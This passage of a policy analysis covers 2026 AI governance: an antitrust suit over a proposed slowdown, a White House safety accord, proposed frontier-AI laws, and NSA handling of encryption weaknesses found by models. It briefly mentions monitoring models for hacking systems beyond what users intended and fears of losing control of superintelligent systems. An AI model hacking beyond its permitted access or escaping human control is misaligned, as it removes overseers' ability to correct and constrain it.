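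David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. In a September 13 post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies were so far ahead that they could slow the frontier by slowing their own work. He told them to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission or a suspension of antitrust law.

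### The antitrust suit

Five days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

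Under the Sherman Act of 1890, a company may delay its own product for almost any reason, but competitors generally may not agree to delay theirs. Customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can collect three times their losses. The subscribers have difficulty proving that there was an agreement. Executives who praise each other's essays may simply hold the same opinion, and the Supreme Court has long protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

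Sacks was right that each company could slow down alone. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it," and the subscribers said in their suit that such an agreement was illegal. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure the companies about the government's plans, but it would not stop private customers from suing.

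### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two-page document commits companies to four layers of control:

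- monitoring of a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it hacks systems its users did not intend it to enter
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a statement that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

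The accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

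A public promise still has some force, because employees and customers can see whether a company keeps it. But these terms are so vague that a company could do very little and still claim to have complied. Even specific promises can weaken in practice. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the leading developers let evaluators in after September but didn't give them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

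Trump's signature also gave the companies no antitrust immunity. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval does not protect an illegal agreement. Companies can usually meet lawfully to discuss safety standards, but agreeing at such a meeting on when to train their next models would be much riskier.

### The calls for a law on November 30

Amodei welcomed the accord but did not think it was enough. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined five parts of a possible law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarizes them in detail:

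- Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, as bank supervisors do.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
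- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safeguards.

Altman and Brockman published their own essay a few hours later. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They thought people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one with the goals its makers intended, if it was far beyond human understanding.

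Competition explains why the developers wanted a law in addition to their own promises. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A company with a three-month lead would give up about half of it by waiting six weeks. A legal waiting period would be longer, but its American rivals would have to wait too.

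The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that Anthropic planned to try a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the one Amodei wanted Congress to impose on everyone. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason for preferring a mandate: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

The developers disagreed about how much power to give the government. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five companies before the November essays.

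| Company | Who would check a model | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency | Yes, if the model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| OpenAI | An expanded Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not addressed |
| Google | Developers themselves, who would certify their models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Certification, not a discretionary power to block |
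| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A new regulator | Yes, through licenses |
| Meta | Government, with early access to partly trained models | No review before release |

Meta's reason was that the United States could lose its lead if it delayed by even a month. Trump has used a similar argument about China to support lighter rules. Amodei's answer was to slow China as well, by blocking its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. That might preserve the American lead, but it would also make it harder to get the cooperation with China that he proposed in September.

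Some critics thought the developers had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. thezvi supported most of Amodei's plan but doubted that required risk reports would have much effect, because a company could follow the wording of the rule without taking it seriously.

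### Whether the rules would protect large firms

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and that the rules would not work for the many small models businesses build for their own use. Townhall gives the example of the federal board that once regulated airlines, which did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years.

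The argument about fixed costs has some force. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.25% of Anthropic's revenue run rate in October. A startup with $200 million in annual revenue would have to spend all of it on a contract that size. But a law could allow much cheaper audits or exempt the startup.

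Amodei replied that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies." Whether that is true depends on the computing threshold Congress sets. According to Hot Air, sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress covered models trained with 10²⁵ operations, while the best current models use about 10²⁷. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. If Hot Air is right, Anthropic's threshold would cover models trained with only about 1% of the computing power used for the best ones, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim.

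Raising the threshold would address much of the complaint but leave out some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. A threshold based on computing power also becomes less useful as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it.

Critics also question whether the evaluators are independent. METR, the nonprofit that Amodei suggested for the role, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic's policy proposals include assigning evaluators at random. Random assignment would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator, but a small field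 with shared funders might still lack independent candidates.

Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* defended Anthropic's motives in June, arguing that its founders had worried about AI's dangers since the beginning and that the company's support for regulation helped it recruit researchers. This is a convincing case for the founders' sincerity, but sincere people can still propose a rule that keeps competitors out. The text of a bill is therefore a better test of Sacks's charge than anyone's beliefs about Amodei.

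Amodei did directly answer one criticism from Sacks, who in September had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that following AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. He also wanted a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Large companies that want protection from regulation usually ask for a federal law that limits what states can require.

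### A power to block, with a defined process

Anthropic's experience in June, when officials acted without a published standard, shows why a developer might want limits but still resist government discretion. A broad power to block models could give the same officials a stronger legal basis for acting that way again. Anthropic also had reason to fear retaliation, because it was suing the Pentagon when the June order arrived.

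Amodei proposed that the government be able to block training and internal use as well as release, but only "subject to a defined administrative process," in Hot Air's paraphrase. Based on administrative law, such a process could include a published threshold, notice of the evidence, a chance to respond, a written decision and an appeal to a judge. Congress could still allow a short emergency block before the hearing, so that officials could stop a dangerous release within hours but would have to justify it soon afterward.

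His proposed thresholds would still leave the agency a lot of discretion. It could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if the model posed no imminent danger, so it would matter a lot who set the thresholds and how often they changed them. But a threshold announced in advance would apply to every developer, and a company could prepare for it before spending billions of dollars on training. Google's certification plan would reduce official discretion further, but it would let each developer judge its own model.

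### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for AI legislation but may face resistance from the White House. Overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

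The bills closest to passing concern exports. In late November, lawmakers were negotiating to add three of them to defense legislation that Congress must pass by the end of 2026. The three bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. None of them would limit what an American company may train or release. Amodei and OpenAI support all three.

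Bills to restrict American developers go further than the companies want. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI, according to Townhall. He and Casar have also proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent systems. Amodei's plan was still an outline, so a supporter in Congress would have to turn it into a bill and settle details such as the threshold and the appeals process.

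### What the developers told the NSA

While the developers were asking for laws, some were already working under private government requests. In the months before December, at least three of them told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. By his account, they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

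The administration asked them to pause the work. One fear was that China might steal it and use it to break encryption. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

The secret became public in stages. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat but urged organizations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. A separate NSA notice the same day was more alarming, describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information," according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).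 Both notices can be right if the danger is serious but will take time to develop, though clearer guidance would have helped organizations decide how urgently to replace their systems.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the federal standards agency. They did not name any affected system. They planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

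### Who paused

Public accounts do not establish which companies paused or for how long. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI neither mentioned the request nor announced a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

Neither company appears to have accepted a complete halt. The companies wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they cited an essay by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued against slowing such research. Anthropic also published papers on November 30 about the mathematics behind the new standards, including an attack that is not yet practical. The companies said this work was unrelated to the secret weaknesses. Anthropic may have paused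 one line of research and continued another, or it may have finished the papers before the request.

A partial pause would also make sense for both sides. The government wanted to keep a working attack from China. The companies wanted to know what their models could do before releasing them, and a company that stopped testing might unknowingly sell a dangerous model. A small team could continue the tests without spreading the results through the company.

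Officials could tighten this arrangement by requiring security clearances for the team or by demanding to see new findings first. Clearances would exclude many foreign researchers, and vetting can be slow. If officials saw findings first, the NSA, which also breaks foreign codes, might want time to use a weakness before anyone repaired it. In the voluntary system of the 1980s, an advisory committee heard authors' disputes with the agency, but the reported requests of 2026 came with no such committee.

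Secrecy also affects people outside the government and the companies. According to The Rupture Brief, the price of Bitcoin briefly rose about 3% after the joint statement, as traders speculated about whether the weaknesses affected the currency's signatures. Officials and the two companies had chosen what to reveal and when, so a few people knew in advance about news that could move markets.

### Unannounced reviews of new models

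VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or describe how officials had stopped them.

Some of these cases may already be public. Officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and asked OpenAI to delay the general release of another. If "several" means mainly these three, the report adds little to what was already known. If officials have rejected other models, they have been exercising a power that Trump expressly declined to create in his June order. They would not necessarily have broken the law, because a company may agree to withhold a model. But after June, a developer would know that the Commerce Department could respond to a refusal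 with a license requirement.

The NSA's influence over AI may also help explain why Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, to lead his Super Intelligence Task Force. VandeHei thinks it almost certainly played a part, and that no other federal agency has the staff and skill to test the best models for such dangers. The drawback of relying on an intelligence agency is that much of its work is classified. Amodei had wanted a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to set thresholds and decide when to block a model.

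### What informal control offers and costs

Private requests let the government act faster and ask for things that no statute lets it demand. The companies can negotiate, avoid a public accusation and keep their models on the market while they fix a problem. VandeHei judged the cooperation over cryptography smart and proactive. There is a good case for that view, because a court case might reveal a weakness before banks and hospitals can replace their systems, and publishing it that early could help attackers.

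The table compares a private request with the license letter used in June and the law that Amodei proposed.

| | Private request | Commerce Department letter | Law with a defined process |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | When the company agrees | At once | After a decision, with possible exceptions for emergencies |
| Penalty for refusing | None directly | Up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation | Whatever Congress sets |
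| Reasons given to the public | None required | None required | As the law requires |
| Review by a judge | Very difficult | Possible on limited grounds | Available to the developer |

Judges usually review an agency's decision only when it is final and has legal consequences, and a request may meet neither condition. In the bargaining test, a low *s*, the chance that a measure survives in court, protects a developer only if there is a measure to challenge. A company that gives in to a request loses that protection, though it can regain it by refusing and waiting for a formal order.

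The First Amendment limits informal government pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it disliked and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing someone's speech. A researcher could invoke these cases if officials threatened a company to stop it from publishing a mathematical paper. Threats meant to stop a model's release would be a harder case, because the legal status of model weights is unsettled.

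Someone would still have to sue, and a company that values good relations with the government may prefer to comply. Outsiders would find it harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to officials' contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that the contacts caused their injuries or would probably cause new ones. An AI customer would have the same difficulty proving that a model was late because of a government request, and might never learn of the request if it was secret.

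Informal control also lets officials treat competitors differently. They could ask one developer to wait and let another release a similar model, and neither could compare its treatment with a published rule. Now that Anthropic sells shares to the public, shareholders could also sue if it gave investors a misleading explanation for a delay that officials had requested. Congress could reduce these problems without revealing technical secrets by requiring officials to record each request, report it to the intelligence committees and let the company appeal to a judge in private.
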